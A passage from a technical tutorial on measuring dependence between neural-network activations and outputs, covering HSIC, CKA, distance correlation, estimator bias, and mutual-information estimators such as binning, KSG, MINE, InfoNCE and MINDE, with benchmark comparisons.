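With Gaussian kernels of bandwidth 1 on both variables, HSIC in the running example is 0.0138. That number is hard to interpret alone, because the largest possible value depends on the kernels and on how X and Y are distributed. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) removes the scale:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)}}$$

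CKA is the cosine of the angle between the centred K and L when each is treated as one long vector (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025). It lies between 0 and 1, and in the running example it is 0.264. Researchers mostly use CKA to compare two representations, such as the same layer in two networks, but the formula also works when Y is an output.

CKA is one of several scores that papers call normalised HSIC, or nHSIC. *An Information Theory-inspired Strategy for Automatic Network Pruning* (2021) uses the name for CKA. Ma, Lewis and Kleijn (2019), in *The HSIC Bottleneck*, use it for a different score, which replaces each centred kernel matrix M with M(M + εnI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and ε a small constant, and takes the trace of the product of the two results. *Spatially Resolved Gene Expression Prediction from Histology via Multi-view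 Graph Contrastive Learning* (2024) adds 1 to each of the two terms under the square root in CKA. On the running example, with the same kernels, the three scores are far apart:

| Score called nHSIC | Value when Y = X² |
|---|---|
| CKA | 0.264 |
| Ma and colleagues' version, as ε approaches 0 | 1 |
| CKA with 1 added to each term under the root | 0.013 |

Ma and colleagues' version gives 1 because it weights all features almost equally, including those that the kernel weights lightly. For variables with finitely many values, it approaches the sum of the squared singular values after σ₁. The largest of these singular values is HGR. As with HGR, if no two activations in a sample coincide and ε is 0, even the shuffled scores for a yes-or-no output are all 1. A positive ε prevents this by reducing the weight of the weakest features, but the score then depends on the size of ε.

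*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) shows that comparisons between layers have a related problem. If every invertible linear transformation leaves a score unchanged, the score cannot measure meaningful similarity between representations with more dimensions than samples. CKA avoids this because only shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling leave it unchanged, and rescaling does so only with a linear kernel or a bandwidth that scales with the data.

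### What the kernel changes

A kernel is *characteristic* if any two different distributions have different average feature vectors. With characteristic kernels on both variables, HSIC is 0 only when X and Y are independent. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth. Ma and colleagues explain that the series expansion of the exponential contains all the moments of the data (averages of its powers), and that these determine the distribution under reasonable conditions.

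The linear kernel is not characteristic. For a unit and a single numerical output, linear CKA is the squared Pearson correlation, so it is 0 in the running example. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), researchers almost always use CKA with a linear kernel, so a published CKA score usually measures linear dependence.

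A characteristic kernel guarantees only what a score of 0 means. To see what determines the other scores, Wang, Yan and Du (2023), in *Interpretation and visualization of distance covariance through additive decomposition of correlations formula*, rewrite HSIC as

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)=\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\;r\big(f_i(X),\,g_j(Y)\big)^2$$

Here r is the Pearson correlation. The kernels and the separate distributions of X and Y determine the functions fᵢ and gⱼ and their weights λᵢ and μⱼ. HSIC therefore adds up squared correlations over a fixed list of function pairs, whereas maximal correlation selects the most correlated pair. Wang and colleagues found that more intricate functions had smaller weights in the examples they examined. They recommend plotting the pairs that contribute most, which shows the shape of the relation as well as its strength.

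A unit with three equally likely values has only two functions on this list: X itself and X², each shifted and rescaled. The output Y = X² has a correlation of 0 with the first and 1 with the second, so its score depends on how much weight the kernel gives X². The bandwidth controls this:

| Bandwidth s | Weight of X divided by weight of X² | CKA when Y = X² | CKA for the threshold unit |
|---|---|---|---|
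| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.634 | 0.738 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.264 | 0.789 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.065 | 0.765 |
| 5 | 99 | 0.010 | 0.752 |

The two units tie at a bandwidth of 0.25, but the threshold unit scores three times as high as the other at a bandwidth of 1. The bandwidth can therefore change how units rank, even though both units determine the output. The bandwidth on Y has no effect in this table, because any kernel on a yes-or-no output gives the same centred matrix up to a constant, which cancels in CKA.

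As the bandwidth s grows, CKA approaches the squared Pearson correlation, which is 0 for Y = X² and 0.75 for the threshold unit. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) proves that the difference between Gaussian and linear CKA shrinks in proportion to 1/s². It estimates that nearly linear behaviour begins when the bandwidth reaches the largest distance in the data. In the running example that distance is 2, and at that bandwidth CKA has already fallen to 0.065. The score is still positive, as the guarantee requires, but a score this small can be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

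A very narrow bandwidth causes a different failure. If the activations are continuous and the bandwidth is much smaller than the smallest gap between them, each sample is similar only to itself and K is the identity matrix. Shuffling the outputs then leaves HSIC unchanged, so the score contains no information about the relation. For example, with a yes-or-no output and 101 samples, CKA is 0.1 whether or not the unit is related to the output.

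The usual compromise is the *median heuristic*, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between samples. It also makes the score independent of the units of measurement, since multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the bandwidth by 10 too. When the outputs are answers to a yes-or-no question, most pairs have distance 0 unless the two answers are about equally common. A median of 0 makes the Gaussian formula divide by zero. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) avoids this by taking the median over non-zero distances only. *MIRCID* (2026), a study of drug mechanisms, does the same but computes the median on training data and the score on held-out data. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* sets the bandwidth to a fraction of the median, which gives more weight to close neighbours. Ma and colleagues use one bandwidth for all layers, scaled by the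 square root of each layer's number of dimensions. Because these rules differ, Gaussian CKA scores from different papers are hard to compare unless each paper reports which rule it used.

### Distance covariance is a form of HSIC

The two measures come from different fields, distance covariance from statistics and HSIC from machine learning. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that they are the same up to a constant factor when the kernel comes from the distance. Choose any reference point z₀ and define the *distance-induced kernel*

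$$k(z,z')=\tfrac12\big(|z-z_0|+|z'-z_0|-|z-z'|\big)$$

With kernels of this kind on both variables,

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y)=4\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)$$

The proof starts by solving for the distance, which gives |z − z′| = k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′). We then substitute this for both distances in the definition of distance covariance and multiply out. Any term that leaves out one of the four values X, X′, Y and Y′ cancels, because X has the same distribution under the joint distribution as under the product of the separate distributions, and so does Y. The remaining term is 4 times HSIC, since each distance contributes a factor of −2.

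For a single unit and z₀ = 0, the kernel is the smaller of the two absolute values if both activations have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. In the running example, this kernel gives an HSIC of 2/81, a quarter of 8/81. Wang and colleagues showed that the factor of 4 also holds exactly for sample estimates.

The constant cancels in the normalised scores, so CKA with distance-induced kernels is the *squared* distance correlation. In the running example, the Gaussian CKA of 0.264 is therefore comparable to the squared distance correlation of 0.316, not the unsquared value of 0.56. The small remaining difference comes from the kernels.

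The theorem also works in reverse. A Gaussian kernel defines a distance, and HSIC is a distance covariance under that distance. Székely and colleagues showed that if the weight had a finite total, the normalised squared score would approach the squared Pearson correlation as the data were scaled down. A Gaussian kernel corresponds to such a weight, and widening the kernel has the same effect as scaling down the data. Székely and colleagues chose the weight 1/t²u² partly to avoid this behaviour. Its total is infinite, which makes distance correlation independent of scale without any bandwidth.

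Distance correlation has a setting that researchers seldom vary, the power to which every distance is raised. Any power strictly between 0 and 2 keeps the guarantee that a score of zero means independence. In the running example, the squared score is 0.52 with a power of 0.5, 0.316 with the usual power of 1, and 0 with a power of 2. At a power of 2, the measure reduces to ordinary covariance and the guarantee fails. Sejdinovic and colleagues found that powers other than 1 can detect some relations more reliably.

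### Biased and unbiased estimates

The standard estimates of both measures are too high when X and Y are independent, because they count each sample as a pair with itself. These self-pairs have the greatest possible similarity in both K and L, however the outputs are shuffled. Székely and Rizzo (2009) show in *Brownian Distance Covariance* that, for independent variables, the estimated squared distance covariance averages about 1/n times the product of the mean distances in X and Y.

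If the unit and output kept their separate distributions from the running example but were independent, the squared distance correlation would average about 0.013 with 100 samples. Its square root is about 0.11, so the unsquared score makes the same noise look larger. The bias also depends on the unit's distribution. With the same output and sample size, it is about 0.010 for a unit that is either on or off and 0.018 for a normally distributed one. These differences can distort a ranking of weakly related units, but they have little effect on a relation as strong as the running example's 0.316.

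The unbiased estimator of HSIC, which *MIRCID* uses, leaves out the self-pairs. Let K₀ and L₀ be K and L with zeros on their diagonals. Write S_K, S_L and S_KL for the sums of all entries of K₀, of L₀ and of the matrix product K₀L₀, and T for the trace of that product. The estimator is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_u=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[T-\frac{2\,S_{KL}}{n-2}+\frac{S_K\,S_L}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]$$

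The unbiased estimator's average over repeated samples equals the true HSIC for any sample size n above 3. Using it for all three HSIC terms in CKA gives *debiased* CKA. This is not exactly unbiased, because it is a ratio of estimates, but it is centred near 0 for independent variables. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) interprets a value near zero as no more agreement than chance would give. Some papers confuse the unbiased estimator with the ordinary trace formula, which is biased. *Spatially Resolved Gene Expression Prediction*, for example, describes the trace formula as unbiased.

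Unbiased estimates can be negative even though the true value cannot. Shen, Panda and Vogelstein (2019) worked out the spread of these estimates in *The Chi-Square Test of Distance Correlation*. When X and Y are independent and the sample size n is large, n times the bias-corrected squared distance correlation has mean 0 and variance 2. With 100 samples, the standard deviation of the estimate is therefore 0.014, about as large as the bias that the correction removes. If X and Y are independent and both binary, about 68 per cent of the estimates are negative. Replacing these with 0 would bring the bias back.

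Shen and colleagues also turned this result into a test that needs no shuffling. At the 5 per cent level, it rejects independence when n times the corrected score exceeds 2.84. For a single unit and a single numerical output, a fast algorithm avoids computing all n² distances, which let Shen and colleagues test a million pairs of observations in under 10 seconds. If running time scales in proportion to the number of observations, scoring 229,376 neurons on 10,000 samples would take about six hours, compared with 158 days at the speed Lopez-Paz and colleagues measured.

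The bias correction is small and takes little compute for single units, but the bias can make up most of the score for whole layers. This is because distances between points in many dimensions tend to be nearly equal.

### Why HSIC is not an estimate of mutual information

Researchers often use HSIC instead of mutual information. *The HSIC Bottleneck* uses it to train classifiers without backpropagation, the standard way to compute how to adjust a network's weights. Under the information bottleneck principle, a layer should keep information about the label and discard other information about the input. Ma and colleagues measured both kinds of information with their version of nHSIC and trained each layer to lower its score with the input and raise its score with the label. On three image-classification data sets, the resulting networks performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

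Ma and colleagues used HSIC instead of mutual information for practical reasons. Mutual information between a continuous input and a layer of a deterministic network is infinite, and estimates made by sorting activations into bins depend on the bin size. HSIC is finite with a Gaussian kernel and takes only a few matrix operations to compute. Neither these advantages nor the success of the training method shows that the two quantities agree, and Ma and colleagues note that HSIC cannot be interpreted in bits or nats.

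Mutual information and HSIC both measure how far the joint distribution is from the product of the marginal distributions, and both are 0 only under independence, provided HSIC uses characteristic kernels. Under dependence, two units can have the same mutual information but different HSIC values. Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so relabelling the activations one-to-one leaves it unchanged, while HSIC also depends on which activations are close together. In the running example, the unit with Y = X² and the threshold unit each determine whether the model refuses, so each has 0.918 bits of mutual information with refusal. With Gaussian kernels of bandwidth 1, their HSIC values are 0.0138 and 0.0412. These are population values, so more data would not remove the difference.

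Papers cite two theoretical links between the measures, and both are limited. *An Information Theory-inspired Strategy for Automatic Network Pruning* states that minimising HSIC with a linear kernel is equivalent to minimising mutual information if the variables are jointly normal. Jointly normal variables are independent exactly when all the covariances between them are 0, so the two measures reach 0 together. This doesn't imply that they rank dependent representations in the same order, and a network's activations and a yes-or-no output are unlikely to be jointly normal.

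*End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024) notes the other link, which is that the population value of Ma and colleagues' version of nHSIC equals the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the separate ones, also called chi-squared mutual information. If this divergence is c, ordinary mutual information is at most log₂(1 + c) bits, but it can be far lower. The divergence is 1 both for the earlier unit that only predicts an answer of probability 0.001, where mutual information is 0.011 bits, and for a unit that identifies which of two equally likely answers the model gives, where it is 1 bit. This version of nHSIC would rank the two units equally, so it cannot replace an estimate of mutual information where the amount of information matters.

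## How is mutual information estimated?

Mutual information (MI) measures how much information two variables share, which neither maximal correlation nor HSIC does. For variables with finitely many values, it is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The fraction compares how often a pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if X and Y were independent. Base-2 logarithms give MI in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. For continuous variables, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

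In the running example (Y = X²), the pair (0, 0) has probability 1/3 instead of the 1/9 that independence would give, so its log ratio is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The pairs (−1, 1) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/3 instead of 2/9, and their log ratio is log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits. The average over the three pairs is 0.918 bits, or 0.637 nats.

MI also equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H is the *entropy*, the average of −log p. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. In the running example, X removes all uncertainty about Y, so the MI equals the entropy of Y. MI never exceeds the entropy of Y, so it is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no output and at most 3.32 bits (2.30 nats) for ten classes, however large the representation. Several of the estimators below fail mainly at higher values, so they can work well for refusals or class labels and badly for text answers.

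### Counting in bins

The simplest estimator sorts the activations into bins, counts how often each bin occurs with each output, and puts the frequencies into the mutual information formula. The estimate has errors because a bin merges activations that may have different outputs, and because the frequencies in a sample differ from the true probabilities.

Merging activation values into bins can lose information, even with unlimited data. Suppose a unit's activation is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the model refuses whenever the activation is more than 1/3 away from 0. The MI between activation and refusal is 0.918 bits. Two bins of equal width give an estimate of 0, because the model refuses two thirds of the inputs in each half. Three bins give the full 0.918 bits, because their edges fall exactly where the output changes, but four bins give only 0.459 bits.

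The position of the bin edges matters as much as the number of bins. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* recommends bins with equal numbers of samples when the data are roughly normal, because equal-width bins leave very few samples in the bins at the extremes.

Using frequencies in place of probabilities has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. Frequencies in a small sample are more uneven than the true probabilities, just as twelve throws of a die seldom show each face exactly twice. Uneven frequencies make a variable look more predictable than it is, so the estimated entropy is too low, by about (r − 1)/2n nats for r categories and n samples. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, applies this to all three entropies in the formula for MI. With a bins and b outputs,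 the joint table has ab cells, and the bias of the MI estimate is

$$-\frac{a-1}{2n}-\frac{b-1}{2n}+\frac{ab-1}{2n}=\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2n}$$

With 1,000 samples and 10 classes, using 30 bins adds about 0.13 nats of spurious information to the estimate, while using 2 bins adds about 0.005. With 30 bins, the estimate for a unit unrelated to the output has a standard deviation of about 0.011 nats, so almost every such unit scores close to 0.13.

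The bias can affect how units are ranked because it varies with how many bins a unit fills. Suppose one unit is exactly 0 on half the inputs and another never repeats a value. If we aim for 30 bins with equal numbers of samples, the first unit's zeros all fall into one bin instead of 15, leaving it with 16 bins. Its bias is then 0.07 nats, and the other unit's estimate is inflated by 0.06 nats more only because that unit is always active.

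The Miller–Madow correction subtracts the expected bias but leaves the variance unchanged. The software package *minet* counts only the bins that contain samples when computing the correction. The correction is only the first term of a series, and it fails when the samples are spread too thinly across the bins. *Consistent distribution-free K-sample and independence tests for univariate random variables* (2014) reports a test in which two variables with a true MI of 0.178 nats were sorted into a grid of 15 by 15 bins. The corrected estimate averaged 0.185 nats with 1,000 samples, but 0.317 nats with only 300 samples for the 225 bins.

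In the extreme case, every activation has its own bin. The estimate then equals the full entropy of the output, even if the outputs are shuffled. This happens easily when binning whole layers, since even two bins per unit give more than a million cells for 20 units.

### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger replaced fixed bins with neighbourhoods that are small where samples are dense and large where they are sparse. Their estimator, known as KSG, works as follows in *Estimating Mutual Information*:

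1. Define the distance between two samples as the distance between their activations or the distance between their outputs, whichever is larger. For each sample i, find the distance dᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3.
2. Count the other samples whose activations are closer than dᵢ to that of sample i, whatever their outputs. Call this number aᵢ. Then count the samples whose outputs are closer than dᵢ, whatever their activations, and call this bᵢ.
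3. Combine the counts:

$$\hat I=\psi(k)+\psi(n)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\psi(a_i+1)+\psi(b_i+1)\big]$$

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and corrects for the randomness of small counts. If we replace it with the logarithm, each sample contributes roughly

$$\log\frac{k/n}{(a_i/n)(b_i/n)}$$

The numerator is the share of samples that are close to sample i in both variables, and the denominator is the product of the shares that are close in each variable separately. KSG therefore estimates the log ratio in the definition of MI around each sample and averages these estimates.

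KSG uses the same distance dᵢ in all three entropy estimates, which helps their errors cancel. If each entropy were estimated separately from its own nearest neighbours, the errors would not cancel, because the k-th neighbour is further away when both variables have to match and the estimates would average the density over neighbourhoods of different sizes.

In simulations, Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimate averaged 0 for independent variables, whatever their distribution or dimension. They could not prove this, but it is a clear advantage over binning, which gives unrelated units positive scores. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, later proved that KSG approaches the true value as the number of samples grows. At realistic sample sizes, it can still be far too low for strongly dependent variables, because it assumes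 that the density is roughly constant within each neighbourhood, while the samples lie in a band much narrower than the neighbourhood.

Repeated values can also inflate the estimate, and they are common because many units are exactly 0 on a large share of inputs. If another sample has the same activation and the same output, the nearest-neighbour distance is 0 and no sample is strictly closer. With k = 1 and 1,000 samples, each such sample contributes ψ(1,000) − ψ(1) = 7.5 nats, although a yes-or-no output has at most 0.69 nats of entropy. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) suggests adding a little noise to separate the duplicates. Some nearest-neighbour methods are designed for such data, including the one in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019).

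### Trained critics

Another family of estimators trains a neural network, called a *critic*, to tell real pairs of activations and outputs from shuffled ones. The critic computes a score T(x, y) for each pair. Whatever critic we use, the Donsker–Varadhan bound holds:

$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;E_{\text{real}}[T]-\log E_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

Multiplying the probability of each shuffled pair by e^T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the joint distribution that the critic implies. The gap between the two sides of the bound is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true joint distribution from this implied one, which is never negative, so the bound holds. The gap is zero when T is the log ratio from the definition of MI, plus any constant.

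In the running example, a critic that only checks whether Y = X² can bring the estimate arbitrarily close to log(9/5) = 0.588 nats, but no higher. To reach the true 0.637 nats, the critic must also score the pair (0, 0) higher than the other two valid pairs, because (0, 0) would be rarer than either of them if X and Y were independent.

MINE (mutual information neural estimation) trains a critic to maximise the right-hand side. Its weakness is that a few high-scoring shuffled pairs can dominate the average of e^T. Suppose a unit identifies which of 1,000 equally likely answers the model gives. Only one shuffled pair in 1,000 then looks like a real pair, so 88 per cent of batches of 128 shuffled pairs contain none. In those batches, the critic can score real pairs ever higher without penalty, and the estimate is too high. In the other batches, a shuffled pair that looks real lowers the estimate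 sharply.

MINE's estimate has high variance. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, also point out that it is no longer a strict lower bound once a batch average replaces the true one. The logarithm of the batch average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average, so subtracting it biases the estimate upward.

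Two other estimators change the troublesome term. NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, replaces it with a plain average:

$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;E_{\text{real}}[T]-E_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T-1}\big]$$

Removing the logarithm stops batch averages from biasing the bound, but the resulting bound is never higher than the Donsker–Varadhan bound for the same critic and is usually lower. SMILE keeps the logarithm and clips the critic's scores to a fixed range, so that no single shuffled pair can dominate the average. Clipping reduces the variance but introduces bias.

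InfoNCE turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. For each activation in a batch of K pairs, the critic scores all K outputs, and training rewards it for picking out the right one:

$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;\log K+E[\log q],\qquad q=\frac{e^{T(x,y)}}{e^{T(x,y)}+\sum_{y'}e^{T(x,y')}}$$

Here y is the right output for the activation x, and y′ runs over the other K − 1 outputs in the batch, so q is the probability that the critic assigns to the right output. Since q is at most 1, log q is at most 0, and the estimate cannot exceed log K. With batches of 128, the ceiling is 7 bits. A critic that always picks the right output from 128 cannot score higher than this, even if it could also pick it from a million. The variance is low, partly because of this ceiling. The ceiling doesn't matter for a yes-or-no output, but for a long text answer the estimate can miss most of the information that the answer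 shares with a layer.

Abdelaleem and colleagues compared InfoNCE and SMILE on two vectors of ten jointly normal variables, using batches of 128 and raising the true MI in steps. InfoNCE levelled off at about 7 bits, and SMILE began to overestimate the MI when it was high. After they cubed one of the vectors, a method based on linear correlations failed, but InfoNCE and SMILE still recovered most of the information after enough training. When they instead passed each vector through its own random neural network, every method underestimated the MI.

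Those tests used fresh data at every training step, so the critics could not overfit. A flexible critic trained on a fixed set of recorded activations can memorise which output belongs to which activation, so the score should come from held-out samples, as with maximal correlation.

For class labels and yes-or-no outputs, an ordinary probe can replace the critic. Barber and Agakov showed that an approximate conditional distribution also gives a lower bound on MI. A probe that predicts the probability of each output from the activations provides such a distribution. The bound is the entropy of Y minus the probe's average cross-entropy loss, so a probe with lower loss gives a higher bound. For example, if refusals have an entropy of 0.637 nats and the probe's loss on new inputs is 0.40 nats, the MI is at least 0.237 nats, apart from sampling error.

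### Diffusion models and estimators trained on simulated data

Generative estimators model the distributions themselves. Fitting separate models to X, Y and the pair and combining their entropies works poorly, because the fitted models are usually inconsistent with one another. MINDE avoids this by using a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

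The conditional version, MINDE-C, gradually adds noise to X and trains a network to remove it, sometimes with access to Y and sometimes without. At each noise level, the network learns the *score*, the direction in which the probability density of the noisy X rises fastest. If Y contains information about X, then knowing Y changes the score. MI is the accumulated squared difference between the two scores:

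$$I(X;Y)\approx\tfrac12\int g(t)^2\,E\big\|s(x_t\mid y)-s(x_t)\big\|^2\,dt$$

Here x_t is X with the noise added up to time t, s is the score, and g(t) sets how fast the noise grows. If X and Y are independent, the two scores are equal and the integral is 0. MINDE's estimates don't have an upper limit like InfoNCE's, but it requires training a diffusion model, and errors in the learned scores can add up to a large false estimate.

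All the estimators so far start from scratch on each data set. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) instead train one network that takes a whole data set as input and predicts its MI. They generated 625,000 data sets for training from 16 families of distributions with known MI, and added variety with reversible transformations, which leave MI unchanged. Each data set had between 10 and 500 samples and up to 32 dimensions. Training took less than four hours on one GPU, and each new estimate takes a single pass through the network.

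MIST's mean squared error was at most about a tenth of KSG's on families of distributions it had seen in training, and about a fifth on new families. On the new families, its mean squared error was still about 8, a typical miss of nearly 3, in tests where the true values ranged from 0 to 40. All the test distributions also came from the same simulation library. Gritsai and colleagues say MIST may be weak on discrete distributions and highly structured data. A yes-or-no output paired with a unit that is mostly 0 is an example of a discrete distribution. MIST also failed consistency tests that true MI always passes, such as the rule that processing a variable cannot add information. Its advantage over KSG is therefore not yet evidence that it would rank a language model's neurons better.

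### Slicing

Sliced MI avoids high dimensions by projecting X and Y onto random directions. Each projection turns a vector into a single number, so a simple estimator such as KSG can estimate the MI between the two projections. Sliced MI is the average of this value over many random pairs of directions. It is 0 only when X and Y are independent, and estimating it takes far fewer samples than estimating ordinary MI. Several studies have used it to compare the layers of neural networks.

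Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Curse of Slicing* that sliced MI is a misleading substitute for MI. Their main example has d independent normal variables in X, each with correlation ρ to its counterpart in Y. The MI is −(d/2) log(1 − ρ²), which grows with d and becomes infinite as ρ approaches 1. In the same limit, sliced MI approaches 0.69 nats when d is 2, and about 1/(2d) nats when d is large. For a layer of 100 independent units and an exact copy of that layer, sliced MI is only 0.005 nats.

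This is because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the two projections have almost nothing in common. The limit is the same when the output is a single number that copies one of the layer's units, because a random direction mostly misses that unit. Sliced MI also comes close to its limit well before the dependence is complete, and barely rises after that. The limit depends on the layer's width, so values for layers of different widths are not comparable.

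Sliced MI also tends to be higher when variables are redundant. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 such pairs have an MI of 83 nats and a sliced MI of 0.004 nats. If we replace every variable in X with the first one, and do the same in Y, MI falls by 99 per cent, to 0.83 nats. But sliced MI rises about 200-fold, also to 0.83 nats, because every random direction now captures the remaining variable.

Semenenko and colleagues found the same reversal in an experiment with five strongly correlated variables. They rescaled the variables in one of two ways, added noise, and measured how much information about the originals remained. Rescaling that removed the correlations preserved 7.48 nats, while rescaling that kept them preserved 3.04. Sliced MI was lower when the correlations were removed (0.17) than when they were kept (1.82). Choosing the most informative directions instead of random ones does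 not solve the problem. For normal variables, the best single pair of directions captures only the strongest correlation, so the score leaves out the rest of the shared information, as maximal correlation does.

### How the estimators compare

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested seven estimators on data with known MI: two nearest-neighbour methods, three critics and two versions of MINDE. Part of the benchmark uses simulated distributions, some distorted with reversible neural networks, and the rest uses real images. For instance, they drew two images independently from the same class, so that the pair shared only the class. With ten equally common classes, the MI is 2.30 nats.

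Their main conclusion is that no estimator wins everywhere. The table shows average estimates, in nats, for jointly normal variables with 100,000 samples, where each dimension adds 2 nats:

| Dimensions of X and of Y | True MI | KSG | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.38 | 6.66 | 5.71 | 5.95 | 7.81 |
| 16 | 32 | 8.14 | 9.81 | 6.05 | 6.24 | 31.00 |
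| 64 | 128 | 4.95 | 9.51 | 5.84 | 6.24 | 99.58 |

KSG is the most accurate in one dimension, but its estimate falls between 16 and 64 dimensions while the true value quadruples. InfoNCE's estimate levels off at 6.24 nats, the logarithm of 512. Only MINDE-C's estimate tracks the true value, but it needs a lot of data. With four dimensions and 100 samples, it averaged 360 nats when the true value was 8. KSG and MINE were much closer, averaging 3.35 and 6.22 nats.

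High MI is hard to estimate even when the data are simple. Two normal variables with a correlation of 0.999999 have an MI of 6.56 nats, and an error in the sixth decimal place of that correlation changes the MI substantially. Single-precision arithmetic can produce errors almost that large.

The ranking changed again on features extracted by an image classifier, which are closer to the activations that interpretability researchers study. With 16 features per image, KSG's error was at most 0.01 nats and the critics' at most 0.03, while MINDE-C's reached 0.23. With 512 features, KSG did not finish within the time limit and MINDE-C became numerically unstable, but the critics' error was still at most 0.05. But on the raw pixels of handwritten digits, where the true MI was 2.3 nats, MINE's error was 0.40 and NWJ's was 1.36. Foresti and colleagues therefore recommend compressing high-dimensional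 data before estimating MI, even with neural methods.

Relating a single unit to a class label is much easier. The closest test in the benchmark pairs a continuous variable with a copy of itself rounded to a few levels. At a true MI of 2 nats and with 10,000 samples, KSG and InfoNCE were wrong by 0.03 nats, MINE by 0.06 and MINDE-C by 0.15. KSG takes the least compute and was as accurate as any other method, so researchers who score hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time gain little from training a critic for each.

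Some estimators are less accurate for rare features. In one test, the two variables take the same uninformative value most of the time and share detailed information only the rest of the time. At a true MI of 3 nats, MINE's error was 1.00 nats, compared with 0.05 for jointly normal variables, and KSG's was 0.63, compared with 0.18. MINDE-C's error hardly changed. The log ratio varies so much between common and rare pairs that its average is hard to estimate, and the critics mostly fail to learn the rare part. A neuron that is inactive on most inputs and informative on a few could therefore get too low a score, even from an estimator that is accurate on other neurons.

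## What goes wrong with distance and kernel measures in high dimension?

Distance correlation and HSIC can score a whole layer at once, but every unit contributes to the distance between two inputs. With thousands of weakly related units, that distance is nearly the same for every pair. This pushes the usual estimates far too high for unrelated layers. It also distorts the population values, which more data cannot correct.

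### Why distances become nearly equal

Suppose a layer has p independent units, each normally distributed with variance 1. The squared distance between the activations on two inputs is a sum of p squared differences, with mean 2p and standard deviation √(8p), so its standard deviation is √(2/p) times its mean. For the distance itself, this ratio is about half as large, which is 7 per cent for 100 units and 1.1 per cent for 4,096. Every input is then almost equally far from every other, and distance and kernel measures have to detect any dependence on the output from these small differences.

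Distances between correlated units concentrate less. For normal activations, the *participation ratio* takes the place of p:

$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here the λᵢ are the variances of the activations along their principal components. The participation ratio is p when the units are independent with equal variance, and 1 when all units are identical. In a layer of 4,096 units with a participation ratio of 10, distances still vary by about 22 per cent, so width alone does not determine how serious the problem is.

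### Unrelated layers can score close to 1

In a wide layer, the distances between different inputs are all close to a common value τ, while each input's distance from itself is 0. With n inputs, double-centring the distance matrix gives values of about −τ(1 − 1/n) on the diagonal and τ/n everywhere else. Any other wide layer gives a matrix of the same form, so the two matrices are nearly proportional and the distance correlation is close to 1, even if the layers are unrelated.

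In *Rejoinder* (2009), Székely and Rizzo credited a commentator named Cope with observing that the bias grows with dimension. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension*, then proved that for a fixed number of samples the distance correlation of two independent vectors tends to 1 as both dimensions grow, provided the coordinates are independent and identically distributed. They illustrated this with 30 samples of uniformly distributed coordinates, drawing one data set for each dimension:

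| Dimensions of X and of Y | Distance correlation | Bias-corrected squared score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.71 | −0.010 |
| 32 | 0.94 | −0.077 |
| 128 | 0.986 | −0.002 |
| 1,024 | 0.998 | 0.054 |
| 16,384 | 0.9999 | 0.028 |

The corrected score in the last column, R\*, adjusts the centred matrices so that every entry averages 0, including those on the diagonal. Székely and Rizzo also turned R\* into a test:

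$$T=\sqrt{\nu-1}\;\frac{R^*}{\sqrt{1-(R^*)^2}},\qquad \nu=\frac{n(n-3)}{2}$$

If X and Y are independent, T approaches a Student t distribution with ν − 1 degrees of freedom as both dimensions grow. With 30 samples, the test rejects independence at the 5 per cent level when R\* exceeds about 0.08. Székely and Rizzo tried 15 dimensions, and only dimension 2 exceeded this cutoff. About one false positive is expected in 15 tests at this level. With 1,000 samples, the cutoff falls to 0.0023.

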